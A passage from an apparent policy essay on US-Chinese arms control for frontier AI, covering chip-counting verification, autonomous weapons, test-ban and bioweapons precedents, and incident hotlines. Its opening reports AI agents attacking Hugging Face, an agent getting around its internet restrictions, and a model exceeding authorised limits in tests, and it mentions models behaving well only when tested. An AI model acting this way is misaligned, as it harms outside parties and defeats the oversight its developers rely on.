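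Companies did pause that summer, however. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. When another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

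These pauses are evidence that companies can stop despite competition. But each company stopped over failures in its own systems and decided for itself when to start again, so the pauses weren't coordinated restraint. It is harder for a company to stop when its own models appear to be working well and the reason to stop is that the whole field is moving too fast.

The White House accord of 29 September doesn't include that either. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", no court can enforce it. No Chinese company signed. It might make a company less likely to miss a dangerous fault, but it wouldn't give China a reason to slow down.

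### What an inspector could count

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI development, each would need to know whether the other was cheating. Such limits would be easier to check than limits on most software, because training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all the best chips come from a few factories, which depend on machines sold only by the Dutch company ASML. A treaty organisation could register each chip as it left the factory.

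The count would have gaps. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in the previous year. Chinese companies can also use chips outside China by renting computing power abroad. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this on 16 November 2026, The Straits Times reports. Inspectors would therefore need to know who is using each chip as well as where it is.

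Big data centres are hard to hide, because they need a great deal of power and cooling, but satellite images don't show what the computers are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. The owner would keep a log of its training runs, and inspectors would check the records from a sample of chips against the log.

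Sampling could work well for registered chips. Suppose a country uses 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for a banned training run. If inspectors checked 300 chips at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if the country had hidden those chips in a secret building and never registered them, the inspectors' sample could not include them.

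A limit based on chips also gets weaker as methods improve. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs on more than 100,000 chips, because that is what a dangerous model needs. If better methods halve the number needed every year, a country could build the same model with 12,500 chips after three years and stay well within the treaty. States would have to keep agreeing to lower the limit.

Inspectors could also check that a company had run an agreed set of tests before using a model, and compare the tested model's digital fingerprint with that of the model in use. If anyone had altered the model, the fingerprints wouldn't match. These checks wouldn't solve the problem of a model that behaves well only during tests.

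**Autonomy.** Far less of this helps with weapons. The only difference between a drone that needs approval for each attack and one that doesn't can be a software setting, and the drone's owners could replace the software the day after an inspection.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in a 2013 working paper that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. They would give a treaty organisation a code computed from the record, which would reveal any later tampering without disclosing the contents. Investigators could ask for the record after a suspicious attack. It could show whether a person had approved the strike, but not how long that person had thought about it. This check would also happen only after the attack, and the army might be at war and refuse to hand over the record.

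In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they make the inspected country easier to attack, and that often no arrangement does both. Counting chips might meet both requirements, since it reveals little about how a country trains its models. Reading the targeting software of an enemy's drones would show inspectors how to fool them, so no army is likely to allow it.

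### One ban that held and one that failed

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had first tried an informal pause, which began in 1958 and lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. They had also tried to ban underground tests, but those are harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets offered no more than three.

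So they left underground tests out and banned only the tests that each could detect from a distance. All three kept to the ban, apart from some radioactive leaks from underground explosions. It succeeded partly because it restricted so little. The three countries went on to carry out hundreds of underground tests, and the arms race continued.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention required much more of states. It banned them from developing or stockpiling a whole class of weapons, but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many in laboratories that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role only in 1992.

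Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had one too until he visited their old sites in 1991. They had given theirs up more than twenty years earlier. The security dilemma can persist after a treaty because a country with no means of checking can assume that its rival is cheating too.

The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross cites the ban on biological weapons as a precedent for one on autonomous weapons. The biological weapons ban helped make those weapons disgraceful, and few countries have sought them. But it is the less encouraging of the two examples as a way to restrain a determined great power.

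### Is AI a harder case than any before it?

The comparison with earlier technologies suggests that how well AI suits arms control depends on the limit in question. It therefore seems too simple to conclude, as some people do, that AI is less suited to arms control than any earlier technology because software is easy to copy and hide.

| | What a rival could detect | Civilian uses | What a violation requires |
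|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | The explosion and its fallout | Almost none | A nuclear weapons programme |
| Biological weapons | Very little from outside the laboratory | Medicines, vaccines and farming | A laboratory and trained staff |
| Training frontier AI | The building and its power supply | Nearly everything the AI does | Tens of thousands of advanced chips, for now |
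| Autonomy in weapons | The attack, but not who chose the target | Navigation and image recognition | A change of software |

Frontier AI looks easier to monitor than biological weapons. A vaccine laboratory can switch to growing anthrax in ordinary equipment that many suppliers sell, but training a leading model takes large numbers of specialized chips that only a few countries make. This advantage will disappear if chip production spreads to many more countries or better methods make the chips unnecessary.

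Limits on autonomy in weapons are among the hardest to verify. They may be slightly harder to verify than limits on biological weapons, since the Soviet biological weapons programme at least needed buildings, as well as staff who could defect.

The table doesn't show how much governments would give up by holding back. Many generals doubted that biological weapons were much use in battle, and the Soviet Union still violated the ban on them. Holding back on AI would mean giving up more, because AI could bring advantages in war and enormous profits in peacetime. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit long-range nuclear missiles, which they valued more than any other weapon. But they could count missile silos from space, and silos, unlike AI, have no civilian use.

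### Hotlines and unwritten limits

Rivals may be able to hold back without a verifiable treaty. States often keep to unwritten limits because each expects the other to abandon them if it does. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of poison gas, which the main armies in Europe had but didn't use on the battlefield in the Second World War. He thought "no gas" worked as a limit because it was simple, whereas allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

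By this standard, "no AI decides to launch nuclear weapons" is a promising limit. It is easy to understand, and no government seems eager to break it. "No major military operation without human involvement" is much less promising, because each side can decide for itself what counts as major.

Limits of this kind suit rivals who think a race is very dangerous and need only some assurance that the other side is holding back. They work badly if a country expects to gain a lot by cheating in secret. An army could secretly let AI systems act without human approval for years, whereas nobody could have used gas on a large scale without the enemy noticing.

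Other agreements are meant only to keep an accident from becoming a war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, and the two navies met every year to go over complaints. The rules needed no inspectors, since each captain could see what the other ship was doing. A similar agreement could require drones to keep a certain distance from a rival's warships, whether or not a person is flying them.

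The new US-Chinese channel for AI incidents belongs to this tradition. It is well suited to an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, if the target were a Chinese company. An early call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But Washington can't warn Beijing about something it doesn't yet know, and OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

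A hotline also requires someone to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. In a flash war between automated systems, the worst of the fighting might be over before either of them could reach a phone. A hotline is most useful in a slower crisis, such as one between ships, and only if the people talking can still order their machines to stop.
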